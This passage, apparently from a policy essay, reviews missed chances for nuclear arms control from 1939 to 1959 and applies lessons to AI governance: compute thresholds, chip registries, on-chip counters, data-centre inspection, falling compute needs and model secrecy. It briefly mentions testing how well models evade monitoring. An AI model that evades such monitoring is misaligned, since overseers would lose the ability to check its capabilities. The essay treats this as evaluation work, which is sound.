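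Governments are publishing less about their nuclear arsenals. Official figures on American and Russian deployments ended with New START. Britain stopped releasing its figures in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would do the same.

The moratorium on testing is also in doubt. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that nobody could tell whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. A senior State Department official later declined to rule out the first full US underground explosion since 1992. In September 2026 Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called Trump's order to prepare for tests a direct threat to the moratorium.

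The argument is partly about whether China has already been testing in secret. A country can muffle a small underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which weakens the shock waves. In 2026, American researchers set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn what such a test would look like from a distance (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The 1996 treaty provides for on-site inspections that could help settle such an accusation, but they cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

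## Could earlier and stronger controls have been achieved?

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit nuclear testing until 1963, or long-range missiles until 1972. Historians disagree about whether they could have agreed on stronger controls sooner. Some think American leaders wasted real chances between 1944 and 1946, when there were few or no bombs. Others think no American offer would have kept Stalin from building a bomb.

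### How to test a claim about what might have happened

In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six rules for judging claims of this kind. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki, 2020) examines each rule. Three tests based on these rules suit the nuclear case.

The imagined change to history should be small, because a large one, such as giving Napoleon missiles, alters so much that nobody can say what would follow. Virmajoki accepts that a far-fetched change can still reveal a cause, but points out that history offers little to compare it with.

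Somebody must also have been able to make the change, and the conditions needed to make it must be consistent with the rest of the scenario. Tetlock and Belkin illustrate the second condition with the economist Robert Fogel's argument that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways. Fogel supposed that Americans would have invented the car engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country inventive enough to have cars fifty years early would have invented railways too.

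Finally, there must be evidence of how everyone else would have responded. This is the hardest test to meet for the 1940s, because Stalin's response mattered most. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have studied Soviet decisions much less than American ones.

Scenarios that depend on a long chain of events deserve particular suspicion. Suppose an agreement needed an American offer, Stalin's belief in it, terms both sides could accept, and compliance afterwards. If each had an even chance, given the ones before it, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time. Three attempts at those odds would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one success if they were independent, but the attempts of 1944, 1945 and 1946 all needed Stalin's consent. If he was determined to have a bomb, all three would have failed.

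Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed to find that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. The nuclear dispute fits that pattern. Historians who blame Washington tend to imagine a different American offer, while those who blame Moscow doubt that any offer would have mattered.

### If the secrecy pact of 1939 had held

Leo Szilard's 1939 pact to withhold fission research from publication needed only one more group to agree, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which could have joined by telegram. The physicists would then have had to keep quiet for less than five months, because Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September.

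The change was therefore small, and one man could have made it, but it would probably have had little effect on the bomb. Withholding publication would have slowed physicists in Germany and the Soviet Union, neither of which came close to a bomb during the war. It would hardly have slowed the British and Americans, who built one, because laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would have kept exchanging manuscripts under the pact.

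The pact also would not have kept the subject hidden from Germany for long. The letters that alerted German officials followed the French paper of April 1939 within days, so without the paper those officials might have started later. But German physicists knew about fission, and several laboratories had the equipment to measure the neutrons for themselves. The pact might have delayed the German programme by some months, but British and American scientists would not have known about the delay and would have feared a German bomb just as much.

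### If Roosevelt had told Stalin in 1944

Niels Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready. Roosevelt had an obvious opportunity to do so when he met Stalin at Yalta in February 1945, but the Quebec Agreement barred him from passing information to another country without British consent, and Churchill was against it. In March, Roosevelt told the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, that the time had come to let the Soviets know how far the work had gone. King understood that Churchill was blocking this.

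Roosevelt's actions suggest that he was also an obstacle. Bohr and Felix Frankfurter each left the White House believing that the president agreed with them. Yet Roosevelt did nothing to carry out Bohr's idea, had officials find out how Frankfurter knew about the project, and signed the Hyde Park agreement with Churchill. On 31 December 1944 Stimson told Roosevelt that the Soviets were spying on the project, but that he wanted to keep them out until they offered something substantial in return. Roosevelt said he thought he agreed. To act on Bohr's proposal at Yalta, the president would therefore have had to reverse a policy he had confirmed several times, not just change the wording.

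Soviet espionage both strengthens and weakens Bohr's case. Soviet agents had been gathering information on the British and American work since 1941, according to a Wilson Center essay on Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima, so telling Stalin that the project existed would have revealed very little. It might also have ended an awkward silence, since Roosevelt knew about the spying and Stalin could not mention the project without admitting to it.

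But Bohr was counting on an offer of trust to impress Stalin, who already knew that his allies were hiding the bomb from him. Stalin's own programme had begun in September 1942, when his State Defense Committee authorised atomic work, and in December 1944 he put Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, in charge of it. The programme was still small while the country was fighting Germany, because it could not spare much for an uncertain weapon, and if Stalin was ever open to persuasion, it was probably during that period.

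Bohr's idea came closest to being tried at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, when Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. The historian Gregg Herken told Sarah Pruitt of History.com that Stalin at once told his subordinates to get Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, to work faster. This is discouraging but not conclusive, because Truman's remark was vague, came after the first successful test, and included no offer of talks.

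An earlier and franker approach might have made Stalin slightly less suspicious, but no Soviet document found so far suggests that he would have given up a bomb in return.

### If Truman had followed Stimson in 1945

Those who see a missed chance most often cite Henry Stimson's plan of September 1945. James Chace's 1996 *Foreign Affairs* essay *Sharing the Atom Bomb* argues that if Truman had followed Stimson and Dean Acheson, the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" that checked the spread of nuclear weapons.

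Truman could have made the offer. OSTI describes a divided government in which Stimson favoured a partnership and James Byrnes, the secretary of state, opposed it. The public had not yet turned against the idea. Historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* that news of Soviet atomic spying later made trusting Moscow "political suicide" for Truman, according to a 2009 review in Times Higher Education. That news broke in February 1946, so Truman had about five months after Stimson's memorandum to act.

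Even then he would have faced strong resistance. Zaidi and Dafoe list three reasons why so many American officials wanted to keep the bomb. It made up for the soldiers who were going home, since the remaining army could not defend Europe. Many thought it would win concessions from Moscow. And most expected to stay ahead for many years, so few feared an arms race. As late as 1948, General Groves called the comparison between Soviet and American industry "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

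The greater obstacle was in Moscow. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August, weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum. Craig and Radchenko find that Hiroshima hardened Stalin's policy, and a reviewer of their book concludes that "there were no Henry Stimsons in Moscow". The historian Vladislav Zubok estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the Manhattan Project, even though the war had ruined the country. Stalin was unlikely to abandon a programme that he was spending so much on just because the United States asked him to.

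One advantage of Stimson's plan over later ones was that it required no inspectors, so Stalin could have signed it without opening his country. But he could also have signed it and kept developing a bomb. American intelligence misjudged the actual Soviet programme and would have had no better means of detecting a banned one. Chace may therefore be right that an agreement was possible, but it is much harder to imagine Stalin keeping it.

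### If the United States had softened its plan in 1946

Bernard Baruch's plan removed the veto over punishments and set a late date for halting American bomb production. Both terms were open to change, and Baruch had added them to the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

Better diplomacy was possible. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and soon regretted it. Walter Lippmann, the columnist, and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued at the time that the veto would make little difference. In the talks, the French, Dutch and Australian delegates foresaw trouble over the veto and tried to turn to technical questions, where agreement seemed more likely. The Americans did not help them, and Baruch's associate Ferdinand Eberstadt wrote a memorandum that set out the limits on the veto in even more detail. According to OSTI, American officials disagreed among themselves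 about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the order of the stages.

Scientists might have pressed for a fairer plan, but the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that they put far more thought into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than into examining the American plan. Oppenheimer, who had helped to write the original plan, later called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", but Summerscales also quotes him as saying that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer".

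Halting bomb production early would have changed more than dropping the veto clause would have. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet negotiators argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. A halt would have met part of that complaint at modest risk, since the United States could have resumed production. But Moscow would still have faced foreign surveyors looking for its uranium.

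Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the original plan and rejected Baruch's at once, but cites no Soviet source for this difference. A set of Stalin's cables, which David Holloway introduces in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, offers better evidence. At first sight, the cables show the Soviets moving towards the American position.

On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Foreign Minister Molotov and Beria that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose all checking. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". On 7 November Molotov proposed calling for permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the proposal two days later.

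The details of the Soviet position suggest that patient bargaining would not have brought the two sides together on inspection. Molotov wanted the inspectors within the Security Council's system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and he proposed them because the Americans were using their absence to score political points. Skobeltsyn himself expected any international body to be American in practice. Two years later, a draft directive still instructed Soviet delegates to oppose quotas on atomic production unless a ban on the weapons came first.

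Holloway concludes that the care Stalin and Molotov took over their proposals does not show that they thought an agreement was possible, or even wanted one. About forty years later, Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet plan, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood that "Truman would not give up atomic weapons". A recollection from so long after the event is weak evidence on its own, but this one is consistent with the order of August 1945 and Stalin's later spending on the bomb.

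In his remark, Gromyko also blamed both governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) likewise holds that Stalin would accept no plan that might preserve an American lead even briefly, and that he was right to expect no compromise from Truman. A softer plan would have been a fairer test of whether Stalin would refuse, and the United States might have given up little by offering it, but he probably would have refused anyway.

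### If the United States had used threats or force

Some Americans and Britons thought the American nuclear monopoly offered a simpler way to keep Stalin from getting a bomb. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay argued for using force before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic plants to American bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war as part of a plan for world peace, and one listener recalled him arguing in a speech for a nuclear attack while there was still time.

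Even milder threats had a poor record. Byrnes changed his mind and offered international control in late 1945 partly because he had found that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets. Stalin had survived a German invasion that killed tens of millions of his people, and an ultimatum would have confirmed his reasons for wanting a bomb.

War would have required much more than a presidential decision. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American stockpile at only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and crews had trouble assembling and delivering them. The Soviet army had shrunk from about 500 divisions to 175, but it still far outnumbered Western forces in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe expect that the Soviet Union would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year and that millions of Soviet citizens would have died, though they admit that they have no clear source for the death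 estimates.

American planners also did not know where to strike. In *The Nuclear Spies*, Vince Houghton argues that the United States learned much about Germany's programme because Groves ran the intelligence work centrally, and failed against the Soviet Union because nobody ran it that way. Jackson introduces the debate over that explanation in *Book Review Roundtable*. Whatever its cause, the intelligence failure ruled out a precise strike. It also helped keep the peace, because officials who thought the Soviet bomb was years away saw no reason to hurry.

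Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the monopoly had already ended. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly write that Truman briefly considered a strike in 1953, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. Truman left office in January of that year, and the test took place in August.

A successful attack would have destroyed plants but not the knowledge of how to rebuild them, so the United States might have had to attack again or occupy the country. The possibility of an attack also gave Stalin a practical reason to keep inspectors out, because their records of Soviet mines and reactors would have given American bombers the target list they lacked.

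### What would have had to be different

Zaidi and Dafoe think failure was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Clearer policy and better-informed officials would not have been enough, they argue, because any set of stages favoured one side and any thorough inspection exposed secrets the other needed to keep. They name five larger changes that might have produced international control:

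- a Soviet Union willing to settle for second place behind the United States;
- fewer conflicts between the two countries in Europe and Asia;
- equal strength in both conventional and nuclear forces, which would have made an even bargain easier to find;
- leaders who looked much further ahead, or feared a nuclear arms race far more;
- a successful American strike or threat that stopped the Soviet programme.

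Most of these are better read as causes of the outcome than as missed chances to change it, because no small change would have removed them. Nobody in 1945, for example, could have decided to give the two countries equal forces or compatible aims in Poland.

Zubok has suggested that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. The death of an old man is a small change to imagine, but those successors would have included Beria, who was running the bomb programme. When Stalin did die, in 1953, his successors were more willing to talk to the West, but they also tested a hydrogen bomb five months later.

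The case for overdetermination is strong, though it too rests on a single history. Because nobody tried Bohr's or Stimson's approach, nobody can know how Stalin would have answered. The evidence supports calling earlier and stronger controls very unlikely, but not impossible. The Americans still had no good reason to withhold offers that would have required little of them.

### The first bomb, the arms race and the later limits

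Arguments about missed chances often treat three questions with different answers as one. One of the three is whether anyone could have prevented the first bomb. By 1941 British scientists had shown that a bomb was feasible, and several governments had physicists who could reach the same conclusion. If the United States had chosen not to build one during the war, Britain or the Soviet Union would probably have built one later. The bomb could have been delayed, perhaps by years, but preventing it permanently would have required an agreement among governments that were at war with one another.

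Whether the arms race could have been avoided depends on whether the term means the Soviet Union getting a bomb or the later growth of both arsenals. The evidence about Stalin shows that a Soviet bomb was very hard to prevent. It does much less to explain the size of the arsenals, since neither government had to build thousands of weapons just because it wanted a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

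Craig and Radchenko would object that half-measures were useless. According to Open Road Media's summary of their book, leaders saw that cooperation had to be total because intermediate steps "would protect no one". They also argue that neither government could tolerate even a 1 percent chance that the other would cheat. That may describe what leaders believed in 1946, when one hidden bomb could have been decisive. But once both sides had large arsenals, later leaders signed treaties that they knew they could not check perfectly.

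Some of the limits of the 1960s and 1970s could have come sooner. In 1946 the Soviet Union objected, as Time magazine put it, that inspection could not be reconciled with national security. It also refused Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal, under which the two countries would let each other photograph their military sites from the air. According to Summerscales, new technology eventually broke the deadlock, because satellites, seismic instruments and air sampling let each side watch the other from outside.

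Because these tools arrived at different times, some limits could have come much earlier than others. American satellites first returned photographs of Soviet territory in 1960 and took some years to become good enough for counting missile launchers, so a freeze like the one in 1972 could hardly have come more than a few years earlier. But air sampling already worked in 1949, so a ban on atmospheric tests could have been checked more than a decade before the 1963 treaty.

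The 1952 proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test relied on this. McGeorge Bundy, who was secretary to the panel that made the proposal and later Kennedy's national security adviser, came to regard it as a missed chance. It required only a small change, which the president was able to make, but the offer would have gone to Stalin, whose scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb.

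A better candidate came in April 1959, when Eisenhower offered Nikita Khrushchev a ban confined to tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev refused and held out for a complete ban, but four years later he signed a treaty much like the one Eisenhower had offered. If he had accepted in 1959 and both sides had kept to the agreement, they would not have carried out the atmospheric tests of 1961 and 1962, the heaviest series of the Cold War.

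## Applying material control and verification to AI

Nuclear controls have worked best on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because every bomb needs one or the other and both are hard to make. People who want to limit advanced AI have looked for a similar ingredient, and most have chosen compute, the computing power used to train and run models. They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Proposed limits for the most capable models often fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

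### Why chips attract regulators

Training data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone with access can copy, whereas compute comes from machines in buildings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators prefer to target compute: large training runs use enough electricity for outsiders to notice, governments can block chip sales, and officials can count computing operations.

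The chips also come from few places. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated advanced production. Factories print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML. Advanced chips are therefore more like Norway's wartime heavy water than like uranium ore, which was too common to control.

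In October 2022 and October 2023 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its controls also cover chipmaking equipment. Haydn Belfield judged the chip controls "mostly successful", although some buyers got around them through third countries. Nuclear suppliers require inspections as a condition of selling items on their trigger lists, but the chip controls provide no way to check where a chip goes after the sale, or whether a barred customer is renting the same computing power from a cloud company.

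### A control scheme, step by step

Several proposals would fill that gap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of eleven mechanisms that would let governments stop training runs above a chosen size. The table compares the main steps in such schemes with their nearest nuclear counterparts and gives Ansari's ratings from April 2026. "Ready" means that working systems or prototypes exist, even if no government has adopted them for this purpose.

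| Step | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Suppliers' trigger lists | In use |
| Registry of chips | Accounting for nuclear material | Needs ordinary engineering |
| Checks on where chips are | Seals and cameras | Software version needs ordinary engineering; tamper-resistant version needs research |
| Reporting of large training runs | Declarations to the IAEA | Ready |
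| Counters and off-switches inside chips | Locks on American warheads | Needs research |
| Inspection of data centres | IAEA inspections | Ready |
| Approval of each large run by several governments | Two-person rule for nuclear launches | Speculative |

A registry would assign every advanced chip an ID and track it from manufacture to disposal. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them individually, as they do fuel assemblies, and avoid the measurement errors that occur at reprocessing plants. A few missing chips also matter less than a few missing kilograms of plutonium, because a large training run needs thousands of chips.

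Trusted servers could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. An unplugged chip sends no reply, so someone would still have to search for it in person.

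The next step is to make developers report large training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess the risks and report serious incidents. The United States also required reporting under an executive order of October 2023, but revoked the order in January 2025. Both governments relied on the developers' own figures. Cloud companies could check these figures, since they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In one test, software recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to hide their activity. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies, or improve an existing model with a run below the threshold.

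### Checks built into the chip

Counters inside the chips would make it harder to lie about the size of a training run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its own operations, but the counters were designed for debugging, and software on the machine can access them. One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip. Each block would hold an allowance that ran down as the chip worked, and would shut off its part of the chip unless a regulator sent a new licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. Another design would seal the chip in a case with a second processor, which would count operations and erase its secret keys if anyone broke in.

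Chips could also keep records for inspectors to check later. Under one scheme, each chip would save regular snapshots of the model during training. The developer would declare the data and methods it had used, and inspectors would rerun a short stretch of the training to see whether one snapshot led to the next. Both sides would have to trust the computers used for the rerun, and nobody has yet worked out a version of the scheme that is both secure and efficient.

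Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become common. The political problem may be worse, because whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's data centres. The United States did not have this problem with its warhead locks because it was locking its own weapons. Some designs would divide the power among several governments, but nobody has worked out in detail how they would share it.

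### Inspection and response

Inspecting data centres needs no new technology, though it takes many people and reveals little about what happens between visits. Power consumption and infrared images could lead inspectors to an undeclared site. Inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power consumption alone, and Ansari found no published study of how often relying on it would produce false alarms.

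A government that detected a violation might have very little time to respond. The American order of 2023 covered clusters of chips capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would finish 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real runs take longer because clusters do not work at full speed, but even the IAEA's most demanding goal allows a month to detect missing plutonium. Once the run ends, the developer can copy the model as easily as any other file. Daley, a university's chief AI officer who draws on arms control scholarship, therefore argues that monitoring must continue during training. He also wants a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run, and penalties that range from closer inspection to loss of market access. The penalties will probably be the hardest part to agree on, as they were with North Korea.

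### The amount needed keeps falling

The greatest difference between chips and fissile material is that physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb. Even the best design needs kilograms, whereas no minimum is known for the compute an AI capability requires. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, falling below the European threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over 15 months.

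Some of the best models are already trained with less compute than the higher of the commonly used thresholds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Ansari notes that one group of researchers had recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶. If the EU had done so, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below it.

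The sixfold figure is uncertain, and a small experiment points to a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data had cut the compute needed twelvefold, and better model designs had cut it 3.7-fold. Together, they had cut it about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. But the largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and many improvements help more as runs get bigger. In an invented example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a technique saves 10 percent at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. The experiment therefore probably understates progress at the frontier.

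The rate at which the computation needed for a given capability falls determines how long a limit would be useful. Suppose inspectors could reliably find any run above 10²⁴ operations but nothing smaller. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be developed without inspectors detecting the run in about two and a half years. At the slower rate, that would take about seven years. Built-in controls might take five and a half to eight years to become common, so at the faster rate they would arrive much too late for that capability.

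### Can the limits keep up?

Defenders of compute limits reply that the most capable systems may still need the most compute. If new techniques work best in large runs, the developers with the most chips benefit most from them. Kaplan, who thinks algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is a good reply if the main danger comes from whichever system is the most advanced, but it does not help much with a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Each year, more developers could afford to reach that level.

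Governments can also revise the thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a standing panel of experts that would lower the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. The European Commission can already change its threshold without full parliamentary approval. Revising a treaty between rivals would be harder, because each change would reopen negotiations. A lower threshold would also cover more developers, including many who posed no danger, and give inspectors more sites to watch.

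Limits could also apply to measures other than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. A cap on loss alone could push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

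SALT I had the same weakness, because it froze missile launchers but not warheads. Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including tests of what finished models can do and how well they evade monitoring. Those tests measure the feared capabilities more directly, but a rival government could not conduct them by satellite.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability for which countries compete by building up chips, factories, talent and energy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a similar objection. Nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, but far fewer businesses depend on enrichment plants than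 on data centres. The objection is strong against capping capability but weaker against tracking chips and factories, which NIPP lists among the things countries are competing over.

Daley examines a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set size in advance and allow monitoring, without having to stop training. He thinks both might accept this to avoid being surprised, but only if neither expected a short lead to become a permanent monopoly. A country that expected a monopoly would have no reason to warn its rival.

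Even this bargain would require each side to show that it had no undeclared training runs. Daley compares missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from above, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A cluster of AI chips is somewhere in between, because outsiders can see the building but not what the chips are doing. Training may also become easier to do without one big building. Companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections.

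Closer monitoring would create the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in nuclear arms control, where inspections that catch cheating also expose secrets. Records of chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, which sites do military work and how a laboratory organises its research. Daley fears a vicious circle. A government worried about spying withholds data, which raises more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the worry about spying. AI makes this worse because better software can extract more secrets from the same records, including those handed over years earlier.

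A similar trade-off has already appeared inside one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators access much like that of employees. In November the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reported that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. A rival government would be much less willing to do that, and an evaluator whom both governments trusted would be hard to find.

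Software might reveal less than a human inspector, who cannot forget what he has seen. An article in Lawfare describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. The participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations, without any of them seeing the others' data. The missile sensor that American engineers devised for the INF Treaty met a similar need. But the organisations in the demonstration were cooperating, and Daley says it is still a matter of conjecture whether such methods would work against a government determined to cheat or spy.

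### What arms control specialists would prepare now

Nuclear specialists tend to worry more about the politics of verification than about the instruments. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), points out that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear work stays civilian, while arms control inspectors check whether governments are keeping their agreements with one another. A chip registry or a reporting law mainly does the first job, so it could work well on private companies and still miss a secret training run by the government that administers it.

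Panda and McKeon also urge AI researchers to settle definitions, begin technical work before an agreement looks likely and set up exchanges with nuclear experts. Definitions matter because a treaty on training runs would have to specify whether a developer who stops, changes the data and starts again has made one run or two, and whether reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

The 1996 test ban treaty is a good precedent for starting work on verification early. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for such a long process, and recommends short rounds of joint testing in which agencies, laboratories and chip makers find out what a verification system can detect and what information it reveals.

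*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) calls for governments, AI companies and security experts to shape AI before its design is settled. It argues that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. This advice is particularly sound for hardware, because engineers would have to build counters and locks into chips years before a treaty needed them. But early planning cannot supply political agreement. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was ready three years before the first Soviet bomb but still failed.

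Baker (2023) draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He studied how three types of nuclear agreement handled verification and argued that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed. Nuclear verification still fell well short of certainty, as the IAEA's trouble with large reprocessing plants shows.

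Baker and Daley disagree less than they seem to. Baker's claim depends on preparations that have barely begun, and Daley also thinks limited monitoring is worth pursuing. But Baker's 2023 study and his 2025 study with Heim and others on confidential oversight both dealt with AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need fewer than 300 of the same chips in two years. Inspectors could still monitor the largest projects, but they would have little chance of finding everyone able to repeat what those projects had done two years earlier.

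## Applying secrecy, state control and international institutions to AI

Writers on AI have drawn on nuclear history to propose secrecy, government-run laboratories, licensing, international agencies and a form of deterrence, as well as inspections and limits on materials. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear case.

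Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works, then followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She left out those that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to military AI. The 43 works deal with four problems: how to govern a powerful technology in its early years, how rival powers should handle the security risks, what international institutions or agreements to build, and how to regulate safety at home.

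Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear strategy offers precise terms for rivalry and deterrence, and failed policies serve as warnings. The plans of the 1940s also make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took such proposals seriously. Hatz also considers it useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

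Her selection favours this conclusion, because an author who thought the comparison worthless would have had little reason to study a nuclear case closely and recommend something from it. Several existing AI rules come from outside nuclear governance. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, draws on product safety law.

### Secrecy when anyone can download a model

Ord's history of the bomb led him to reject some people's hope that a project close to building very powerful AI could work in secret and use its lead to make the system safe. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so he infers that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory guarded as well as Los Alamos. Rivals would then stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety research put off until the last moment.

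A leak may also matter more in AI. Soviet spies could steal a bomb design but not the uranium or the plants needed to use it. An AI company that already has enough chips might use a stolen idea within weeks and could run a stolen model almost immediately.

A company can guard a finished model more easily than it can guard ideas. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and few employees need to copy the files that store them. But many researchers change jobs, and they take the ideas they know with them.

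In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged unusually good at hacking. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which hid even its existence, the company publicly announced the model and described what it could do. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The restriction gave defenders time, which is more valuable in computer security than it was in 1945, because programmers can repair a software flaw but nobody could make a city safe from an atomic bomb.

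It did not give them much time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If that estimate is right, other developers would have caught up by about November even if nothing leaked. Anthropic itself released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

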